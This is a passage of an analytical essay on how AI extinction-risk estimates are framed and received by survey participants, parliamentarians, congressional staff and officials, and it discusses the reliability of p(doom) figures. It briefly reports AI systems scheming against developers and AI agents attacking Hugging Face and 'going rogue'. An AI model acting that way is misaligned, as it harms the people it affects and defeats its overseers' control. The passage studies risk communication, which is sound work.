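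### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics accept that talk of extinction alarms people but argue that it distracts them from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

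Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so the writing would not vary between groups. They asked people what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

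| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment. The fall was nearly statistically significant but did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that extinction headlines do not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

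The experiments are good evidence that individual readers can worry about both extinction and present harms, but they don't test whether extinction displaces present harms from a legislature's agenda. People taking a survey can rate every danger highly, while a parliament with time for one AI bill, or a newspaper with room for one AI story, has to choose between them.

In the third experiment, people rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, which is relevant to the expected-deaths calculation. This result is consistent with psychic numbing, though a ten-point scale also leaves little room to distinguish a disaster from a far greater one.

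### Getting people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

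The survey used best-worst choice, also called MaxDiff. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. After 15 questions, a respondent had seen each message three or four times on average. A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores about zero. This method prevents people from rating every message highly, a common problem with ordinary rating scales.

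Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the persuasive tactic, such as citing a consensus or telling a story. They did not set out to compare ways of stating a probability, so their results do not show whether an aeroplane comparison would have helped the extinction messages.

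They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. Each explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

Best-worst choice also measures only relative appeal. Suppose 6 people in 100 would sign a petition after reading a message about jobs, 3 after reading one about extinction, and 1 after reading no message. The extinction message would come last in a best-worst survey, even though it tripled signatures compared with no message. Johanna compared her articles with a control group, so her results and the Seismic Foundation's ranking can both be correct.

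*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a preregistered trial from March 2026 that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had sought funding for the trial because "virtually no empirical research" existed on the subject, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

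Those scores are not percentages of people who would act. By the end of the trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers all participants, so it cannot show which harm persuaded the signers. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms already happening and on harms to people they cared about.

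The British and American results differ on jobs, which came first in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey but well behind environmental harm in the other study. The studies used different countries, methods and messages. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental harm, so their survey can't show whether it would have beaten jobs. Extinction came last in both studies, which makes that finding more reliable than either study's finding about which message came first.

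*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also supports its argument with a real-world comparison. About 300 people joined the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak because signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a protest, and because the townspeople were asking for something local officials could grant.

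Other research suggests that changing people's beliefs may not change their actions. In ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy*, which tested climate messages on 13,000 Americans, some messages changed beliefs but did not increase donations to environmental causes. Likewise, someone whose estimate of extinction risk rises from 13.5 to 20.3 percent may not act any differently.

People whose main concern is extinction may get laws that do little to prevent it if they switch to talking about jobs or children. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to independent audits and compulsory safety tests, which could also reduce catastrophic risks, but they acknowledge that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. The Engagious script is meant to avoid this by starting with present problems, moving on to the Hugging Face attack and future dangers,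 and ending with specific laws. Nobody has yet tested that order against a script that starts with extinction.

### A trial of the framing devices

No published experiment appears to compare the aeroplane, expected-death or safety-target framing of AI risk with a bare percentage. A trial could test whether these framings work by varying both the framing and the probability. Researchers could ask participants to imagine that a panel of experts had given the estimate, which would avoid presenting an invented figure as real.

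| Framing | At 3 percent | At 0.003 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Bare percentage | A 3 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 | A 0.003 percent chance |
| Aeroplane | The same, and a question about boarding a plane with a 3 percent chance of crashing | The same, with a 0.003 percent chance |
| Expected deaths | The same, and an average of 249 million deaths | The same, and an average of 249,000 deaths |
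| Safety target | The same, and a yearly risk four times the British limit for the public | The same, and a yearly risk about 1/250 of that limit |

These make eight groups, and a ninth would read nothing about the risk. The ninth is needed because 3 percent is lower than many people's own estimate, so even the percentage alone could reduce their concern.

The researchers should ask all participants to estimate the risk themselves and give their view of a specific policy with a stated cost, then invite them to sign a real petition. They should also check understanding, for example by asking participants shown the expected number of deaths what the most likely number is (the correct answer is zero). Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

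The petition determines how many people the trial needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in signatures from a proportion p₁ to a proportion p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If 25 percent of people would sign after reading the percentage alone, detecting a rise to 30 percent would require about 1,250 people per group. Nine groups would require about 11,250 people, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments. Testing several framings at once would require somewhat larger groups, because more comparisons raise the chance of a false positive.

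Testing a framing at both probabilities would show why it works. If the aeroplane comparison raises support at 3 percent but makes little difference at 0.003 percent, it helps people take a substantial risk seriously. If it raises support by the same amount at both, it is probably encouraging probability neglect, because the second risk is a thousand times smaller. The safety-target framing might do better on this test, since people would learn from it that one risk is above a regulator's limit and the other far below it.

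## What happens when the audience is lawmakers and officials

Unlike survey participants, lawmakers have little time, choose which problems to work on, and have to defend in public whatever they sign. Nobody appears to have tested how they respond to the aeroplane comparison or to estimates of expected deaths. However, campaigners have described about 200 meetings with British parliamentarians and American congressional staff, and researchers have studied how officials handle probabilities in other fields.

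### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI began briefing members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures in autumn 2024, with no contacts there. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 of them, and one in three had agreed to support a public statement that mentions the risk of extinction. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 14 of them with staff only, and more than 100 supporters of the statement. When ControlAI first showed the statement to MPs and staffers, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The number of supporters shows that this prediction was wrong, even without a comparison group.

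Most of these parliamentarians knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots. García Martínez expects that if she opens with "AI poses an extinction risk", they will ask how, and she lacks the authority to convince them on her own. So she begins with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. She tells them about Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She explains what worries the signatories only after that. She also uses opinion polls, newspaper articles, research on AI systems that scheme against their developers, and the argument that AI should have to meet safety standards like those of other high-risk industries.

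Neither of her accounts mentions a probability of extinction. Their percentages measure other things, such as how many parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI (80 to 85 percent) or how many Britons want developers to prove that AI systems are safe before release (87 percent). She also quotes Amodei's remark that researchers may understand 3 percent of how AI systems work. A parliamentarian may have asked about the odds of extinction during a meeting, but the odds don't seem to have been part of the pitch. We therefore can't tell from the campaign whether officials round a 3 percent risk down to zero, though it suggests that an advocate can win their support without giving a number.

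Signatories of the statement don't have to choose a number either. It reports that scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction treated as a global priority, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. An MP could sign it whether they put the risk of extinction at 0.38 percent or 25 percent.

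An experiment on aid policy gives some support to leading with names. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that policymakers would accept a programme with a 5.4 percentage point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended it. Most of the people on ControlAI's list are not local experts in that sense, but García Martínez also quotes Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, who said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

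Citing famous people can also make lawmakers suspicious. Some parliamentarians told her that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

Other objections and questions had little to do with probability, so restating 3 percent as 249 million expected deaths would not have answered them. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous project, and a staffer said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Others doubted that governments could control AI when they had failed to remove harmful videos from the internet. Another parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what he or she could do. After that, García Martínez began suggesting practical steps earlier in the conversation.

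### How much the signatures show

García Martínez leads the campaign she describes, and she had no comparison group that heard a different pitch. Parliamentarians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who don't reply. She also credits outside events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing her to colleagues, and new signatures became easier to get.

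An Effective Altruism Forum assessment co-written by lgonza reports that ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. It also reports that about 48.5 percent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. If this rate was calculated the same way as the earlier rate of one in three, roughly three in five of those briefed after May 2025 signed. García Martínez advises keeping about 80 percent of a pitch unchanged, so the improvement may be due more to the existing supporters and the news than to better wording.

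The assessment is not fully independent of ControlAI. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote it. They took their figures on the campaign from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate. The result depends on who counts as a parliamentarian, as the yearly averages for four of the campaigns show.

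| Campaign | What it asked for | All lawmakers per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | Signature on the AI statement | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | Support for a climate and nature bill | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | Support for a referendum on the European Union | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask, from 2005 | Signature on a motion for a climate law | 118 | 118 |

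ControlAI and Zero Hour recruited MPs at the same rate, but ControlAI recruited lawmakers overall about twice as fast because it won over more members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's task was harder in one respect, because the other campaigns were about issues that politicians already knew well. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

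A signature also commits an MP to much less than a vote does. Two debates in the House of Lords followed the campaign, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it when lgonza and the co-author published their assessment. ControlAI has mainly briefed backbenchers and peers, but the government controls most of what becomes law. lgonza and the co-author counted 314 AI-related meetings at the British technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Industry representatives outnumbered all others by almost nine to one, and none of the meetings were with ControlAI.

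ControlAI could test its own pitch by adding an expert's percentage to half of its briefings, chosen at random. With 70 briefings in each half and a usual success rate of 48.5 percent, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 23 percentage points, whether the number helped or hurt. Detecting a smaller effect would require more briefings or cooperation with campaigns in other countries.

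### Congressional staff in 2023

Earlier meetings in Washington show that agreement can lead to very little. In May and June 2023, a Center for AI Safety employee who writes as Orpheus met congressional staff 50 to 70 times. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes the staff as unexpectedly open-minded. Orpheus had feared they would dismiss extinction as science fiction, but few had firm opinions, and some were already worried about AI like Skynet, the hostile system in the *Terminator* films.

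Many staffers seemed to take the risk seriously but had no plans to work on it. They had perhaps a hundred other priorities and were glad someone else was thinking about this one. About a tenth of the offices were considering AI legislation. Orpheus met only about four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill. People often asked for draft legislation, which Orpheus had not brought.

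These staffers accepted that the risk mattered rather than rounding it down to zero, but they left it to others. Stating the probability more alarmingly might therefore not have changed what they did.

However, the account is weak evidence about how officials respond to extinction messages. Orpheus usually included loss of control in a longer list of dangers and would emphasise it more another time. Staffers are also polite to visitors, so a friendly meeting proves little. Orpheus and García Martínez both looked for more concrete signs of interest, such as introductions to colleagues. Two of the introductions Orpheus received were to members of Congress.

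### Officials given numbers or words

Experiments on national security officials come closer to testing how a percentage affects decisions. Some intelligence experts argue that numbers make an analyst's guess look more scientific than it is, which makes leaders too willing to act. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this claim in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 officials, most of them military officers on advanced courses, and on about 3,000 members of the public.

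In the first experiment, 208 officials at the National War College considered three imaginary decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. The researchers randomly assigned each official to read the chances as words, such as "likely", or as percentages, such as 65 percent. The officials then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale. Another 199 officials at Air University considered one version of the hostage rescue.

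Reading percentages instead of words made people more cautious. At Air University, average support for the rescue was 5.33 among officials who read words and 4.52 among those who read percentages. Support for waiting was 3.14 in the first group and 4.11 in the second. Percentages also reduced the public's support for acting, by an average of 0.45 points across the three decisions.

The effect on officials looks fairly solid for one version of the hostage rescue scenario but uncertain for other decisions. At the War College, numbers lowered average support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The only significant drop there, of 0.92 points, was for the same version of the hostage rescue that the Air University group read.

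How it applies to AI also depends on which decision an official is making. More caution would favour restrictions if the official is deciding whether to let a company build superintelligence, but it might lead the official to wait for better evidence before passing a costly law. The chances in that hostage scenario were also all 35 percent or higher, so we can't tell from the experiment how officials react to a 3 percent chance.

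On the scale of words that Friedman and colleagues used, the lowest term, "remote", covered everything from 0 to 14 percent. A briefing that used this scale would describe the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the 3 percent in the example and Hinton's 10 percent with the same word, while one that gave the numbers would show how far apart they are.

In the second experiment, the War College officials and 1,561 members of the public gave their own probabilities for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered with percentages were less accurate than those who chose words. Their average Brier score, which squares the gap between each probability and the true answer, was 14 percent worse. They also chose very high and very low probabilities more often. Among the more accurate half of participants, there was no significant difference between words and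 numbers.

If the same happens with AI, a minister asked for a personal estimate may give one closer to zero or to certainty than their knowledge justifies. Training might help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. But estimates of human extinction can't be used to train a minister, because nobody can score them in time.

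Officials also respond to whether a choice involves gains or losses. *The Biases of Policymakers* found that staff at the World Bank and Britain's former aid department avoided risks when choosing between gains but took them when choosing between losses. A law imposes a definite burden, while extinction is only a possibility, so an official who sees both as losses might prefer to risk extinction. However, people also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which would push the official towards the law.

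### How officials change their minds

Officials can be keen to see evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020), a study involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors and other officials would pay their own money for research findings and changed their beliefs after learning them.

Policymakers may not give all evidence the right weight. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. Participants spread probability over a range of possible effects to estimate how much a school programme would raise enrolment. They then saw two invented study results and estimated again. The researchers randomly varied whether the results were better or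 worse than the participant's first estimate, and whether they came with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals.

Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad. In one analysis, they moved an extra 17 percent of the way from their first estimate to the new result when the news was good. In a stricter analysis, the difference was 8 percent and not statistically significant. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the confidence intervals, though the evidence for this was less consistent. In the paper's calculation, a typical participant who had seen six studies would think a programme about 9 percent more effective than the evidence justified, and would be too sure of that estimate. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but the two groups' biases did not differ significantly.

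A minister who hopes that AI will bring economic growth might similarly accept a reassuring forecast more readily than an alarming one. This is a guess, because the experiment was about how well aid programmes work, not how likely a disaster is. The finding on confidence intervals is more directly useful. An official who hears "3 percent, but estimates range from 0.38 to over 10 percent" may remember the 3 percent and forget the range.

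Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval. With AI risk, though, a sample size could mislead officials. The latest AI Impacts survey analysed 1,580 replies, so its 10 percent median is a fairly precise measure of what those researchers think, but an official could easily mistake it for a precise measure of the risk.

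### The resignation in September 2026

In September 2026, politicians encountered a probability estimate without a briefing to prepare them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that his post had over 110 million views on X. Hubinger publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the probability at over 10 percent within a decade. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

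Many people online were alarmed. Others called Hubinger's post a public relations disaster, or suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing shortly before a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. García Martínez had met the same suspicion in Parliament, and giving a percentage did not prevent it in Hubinger's case.

Congress reacted within days. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, mainly because of Coxon's resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to ban the development of superintelligence, invited colleagues from both parties to a private briefing the following week. The planned speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the attack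 on Hugging Face.

These politicians did not treat the risk as zero. According to Axios, people outside the AI companies increasingly heard such estimates as a safety alarm. But Hubinger's figure was over 10 percent within ten years, so an official who ignores anything below 5 percent would have noticed it, but might still ignore an estimate of 3 percent by 2100.

The number can't have been enough by itself, because similar numbers had circulated for years without a comparable reaction in Congress. Hinton had given 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk up to 20 percent, and Amodei 25 percent only a year earlier. Semafor's sources credited the reaction to Coxon's resignation and did not mention Hubinger's estimate.

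Senator Josh Hawley may have taken Coxon seriously because AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, not because of anyone's percentage. He was preparing to investigate the attack and sent OpenAI 16 questions, in a letter that also referred to other incidents of AI models "going rogue". In the Engagious sessions that August, an account of the same attack had also worked better than the warnings of AI executives.

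Congress was also under pressure from OpenAI, which asked congressional offices on 9 September to pass AI safety legislation, and from the midterm elections about two months away. Some members had been worried for much longer. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that the Republican congressman Eli Crane asked experts at a House subcommittee meeting on 16 April whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill everyone but that the government should fund safety research seriously. The account includes no estimate of the probability.

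With so many causes, nobody can tell how much of the September reaction was due to the 10 percent estimate. A fairer test would compare it with the reaction to a similar resignation in which no number was given, or to a similar estimate made in a year without rogue agents. Amodei's 25 percent estimate in 2025 is the closest example of the latter. Congress did not respond to it in the same way, but he was a chief executive giving an interview and had not resigned in protest.

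A quick reaction from lawmakers does not guarantee a law. LaCasse thought the chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November election might be remote. House Democrats were preparing for a select committee on AI with the power to compel evidence, but they would need to win control of the chamber to create it. Some Democrats on existing committees might also resist giving up authority over AI.

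## Whether the framings mislead

Dividing a 3 percent estimate by a nuclear safety target, or multiplying it by 8.3 billion people, can make a guess look like a measurement. Every framing has the same problem, including the plain percentage, and a better comparison would not solve it.

### No reference class, theory or record

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for the objection in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events. But they argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public, especially before a step with serious drawbacks, such as restricting the release of open AI models, and that forecasters of extinction can't supply such reasons.

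One way to justify a probability is to count similar past cases, called a reference class, as insurers do with the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

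Another way is to calculate from a theory. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and no one has a reliable model of either.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament of late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100, but a quarter of these experts said 0.25 percent or less and a quarter said 12 percent or more. The entrants had months to persuade each other and a financial incentive to do so, but few changed their minds.

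A good record on other questions doesn't settle who is right, partly because scoring rules barely detect people who exaggerate small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below a floor, ε. Only about a fraction ε of events fall below the floor, so the average gap between their scores is tiny: about ε² under logarithmic scoring and ε³ under the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap grows with one over its square, so it is roughly:

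N ≈ 1/ε⁴ (logarithmic) or N ≈ 1/ε⁶ (Brier)

With a floor of 1 percent, that comes to 100 million forecasts or a trillion. The argument is weaker against higher estimates. With a floor of 10 percent, the same formulas give about 10,000 forecasts or a million, and a large forecasting site might collect 10,000. Even then, skill at predicting elections might not carry over to predicting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates, because a forecaster who is unsure of the probability does best by reporting the average of the values they consider possible, and a few high values can dominate that average. Someone who thinks 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent are equally likely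 would report 2.8 percent, although half of those values are 0.1 percent or lower. This last effect isn't a bias if an official wants to calculate expected deaths, because the average is the correct figure for that purpose.

After Hubinger's estimate in September 2026, Shendruk (2026) made the same objection more bluntly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that the public is being asked to trust an expert's reputation instead of a method, and that pooling many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Her article also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shows that even a critic of the estimate can accidentally make it more alarming.

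The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes, in a passage quoted by The Irish Times, that predictions vary so widely because "we are clueless". Yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than forecasters who give much higher figures. If nobody knew anything, she would have no reason to prefer one group's estimates to the other's.

### Acting on judgement anyway

Governments often make grave decisions without a reference class. In 2011 President Barack Obama approved the raid on al-Qaeda leader Osama bin Laden's hideout, although his advisers put the chance that bin Laden was there at anywhere from about 40 to 95 percent. The reply, then, is that ministers can regulate AI on similarly uncertain estimates.

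The precedent supports less than that. Analysts had watched the compound for months, and their highest estimate was little more than twice their lowest. Hubinger's figure for extinction is at least 26 times the superforecasters', and covers a much shorter period. Narayanan and Kapoor cite earlier work recommending that leaders judge an estimate by how good the evidence is and how far reasonable people disagree. For AI risk, the evidence is weak and the disagreement is wide. Officials may still have to act on such estimates, but they shouldn't treat them as well supported.

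A second reply is that refusing to give a number hides an assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, and say such restrictions are likely to increase extinction risk. That claim is also a judgement about an event with no reference class. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, arguing that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and so can't justify confidence that restrictions are unnecessary.

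Their best defence is the principle that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify their estimates. Someone who accepts this can oppose a law without believing that the risk is small. But a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on other people. If the burden of proof falls on whoever imposes the risk, as it does on a drug company, the same ignorance about the risk counts against the developer.

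Listeners may also interpret a number differently from how the speaker meant it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have called someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

### The same policy at 2 percent and 17 percent

The disagreement over numbers would matter less if every plausible estimate led to the same policy. One reader of Hanania claims that estimates of 2 percent and 17 percent do, but whether that is true depends on the decision. As a doctoral researcher argues in a comment on Marcus's newsletter, a probability of doom matters only in relation to the threshold at which someone would act differently.

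A simple calculation shows where that threshold lies. If a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk with probability P, and the disaster would cause a loss of L, the measure is worth taking when:

C < r × P × L

Suppose the measure removes 1 percent of the risk, and the government counts only the lives of 330 million Americans, at $7 million each. The 1 percent is invented for illustration, and putting a dollar value on each life has the same problems here as whenever economists apply it to extinction.

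| Chance of extinction | Value of removing one-hundredth of it | Measure costing $10 billion | Measure costing $200 billion | Measure costing $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $88 billion | Worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| 2% | $462 billion | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 17% | $3.9 trillion | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |

The reader's claim holds for the $10 billion measure, which would be worth its cost even if the chance of extinction were about 0.04 percent. Compulsory incident reports, independent tests and plans for an emergency shutdown could also be worth their cost at a low probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the other side of the debate, but they also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Englander adds that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

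For a measure costing $200 billion, the claim holds at 2 and 17 percent but fails at 0.38 percent. For one costing $1 trillion, it holds at 17 percent but fails at 2 percent. A long halt to AI development could cost even more, so its advocates have to argue about which estimate to believe.

It also fails for a decision about whether to go ahead at all, if that decision rests on the simplified version of Bostrom's surgery argument. A person with 40 years left should accept a 0.38 percent risk of dying if success would add about two months to their expected life. At a 2 percent risk, success would have to add ten months, and at 17 percent, more than eight years.

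The reader's reason was that anyone would want to cut either probability by a few orders of magnitude. This reasoning depends on a safety target, and a strict enough target gives the same answer for both probabilities. Spread over 74 years, even 0.38 percent is about 5,000 times Russell's looser limit for extinction. But 2 percent is nearly three times the British limit for members of the public, while 0.38 percent is within it.

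### Separating evidence from ignorance

Two people can give the same probability for very different reasons, and a framing device hides this. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the evidence guarantees only that the chance is at least one in six, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could all have stars, so the chance could be as high as four in six, which he calls Plausibility, and the gap between the two is ignorance.

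He suggests describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then C / (C + N). A 3 percent estimate could come from either of these experts:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident expert | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 | 3% | 3% |
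| Uncertain expert | 0.0003 | 0.0097 | 0.99 | 3% | 99% |

The first expert has strong reasons to think humanity will survive, while the second knows almost nothing either way. An official might want research from the second expert first, but "249 million expected deaths" describes both views equally well.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He accepts that the answers would also be guesses, and doesn't claim that they would be more accurate. His method could also create a new framing device. A campaigner could announce that extinction is "99 percent plausible", and few listeners would realise that the 99 percent represented ignorance about whether it will happen.

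### Which comparisons people accept

Specialists in risk communication have argued for decades about which comparisons are fair. In *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988) ranked comparisons for chemical plant managers who had to explain pollution to their neighbours. The table gives examples from each rank, each with a possible equivalent for AI.

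| Rank | Comparisons in the manual | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1, most acceptable | With a standard, or with other estimates of the same risk | 3 percent beside the superforecasters' 0.38 percent |
| 2 | Between acting and not acting | The risk with and without a licensing law |
| 3 | Between average and peak risk | An average year and a year of rapid transition |
| 4 | With costs, benefits or other causes of the same harm | Extinction by AI and by asteroid |
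| 5, rarely acceptable | With an unrelated risk | Extinction by AI and a plane crash |

The classic fifth-rank mistake is to tell people at a public meeting that the factory's fumes are less dangerous than their drive to the meeting. People choose to drive, know the danger and control the car, so they hear the comparison as a claim that they have no right to object. The aeroplane comparison belongs at the bottom of this ranking. Nuclear safety targets are harder to place because they are standards, but for a different technology.

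The manual based its ranking on experience, and experiments have not supported it. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four diverse groups to judge the manual's 14 examples and found no correlation between their ratings and the predicted order. Critics thought the ranking might do better in a more hostile setting. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, tested both the original scenario and an angrier one on over 200 New Jersey residents and found no correlation in either. People's preferences also differed so much that no single ranking would have suited everyone.

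Slovic, Kraus and Covello, two of whom had helped write the manual, responded to the 1990 result in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They were particularly surprised that people had rated comparisons with unrelated risks fairly well, since critics had dismissed such comparisons as "the kindergarten of risk". One possible reason for the ratings was that the example was explicitly meant only to put the risk in context, and did not claim that a smaller risk must be acceptable.

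They ran a mock trial with 117 people rather than testing the ranking. In the trial, a company was accused of exposing a school to asbestos. Everyone read that three years at the school added 0.23 in a million to a person's lifetime risk of death. Some also saw a table that listed a risk of 11 in a million for peanut butter and 170 in a million for diet soft drinks, along with an expert's statement that the asbestos did not worry him. A third group then read another expert's criticism of the table.

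| Information | People | Average perceived risk, 1–7 | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk figure only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Figure and comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| Figure, comparisons and criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons reduced people's concern, and a short criticism cancelled the whole effect. The exact figures are uncertain because the first two groups were so small. Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, repeated the trial and found both effects again, but much weaker. People's general beliefs about risk and their social background seemed to matter more than either the comparison or the criticism. When the company's expert addressed likely criticisms in advance, people were less likely to change their minds after hearing them.

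These studies tested only comparisons meant to reassure, not ones meant to make a risk seem more serious. If alarming comparisons behave similarly, an advocate's aeroplane comparison could lose its effect as soon as an opponent mentions that aircraft have crash records. Admitting this at the start would be more honest, and Johnson's result suggests it might also work better.

### Whether a range costs trust

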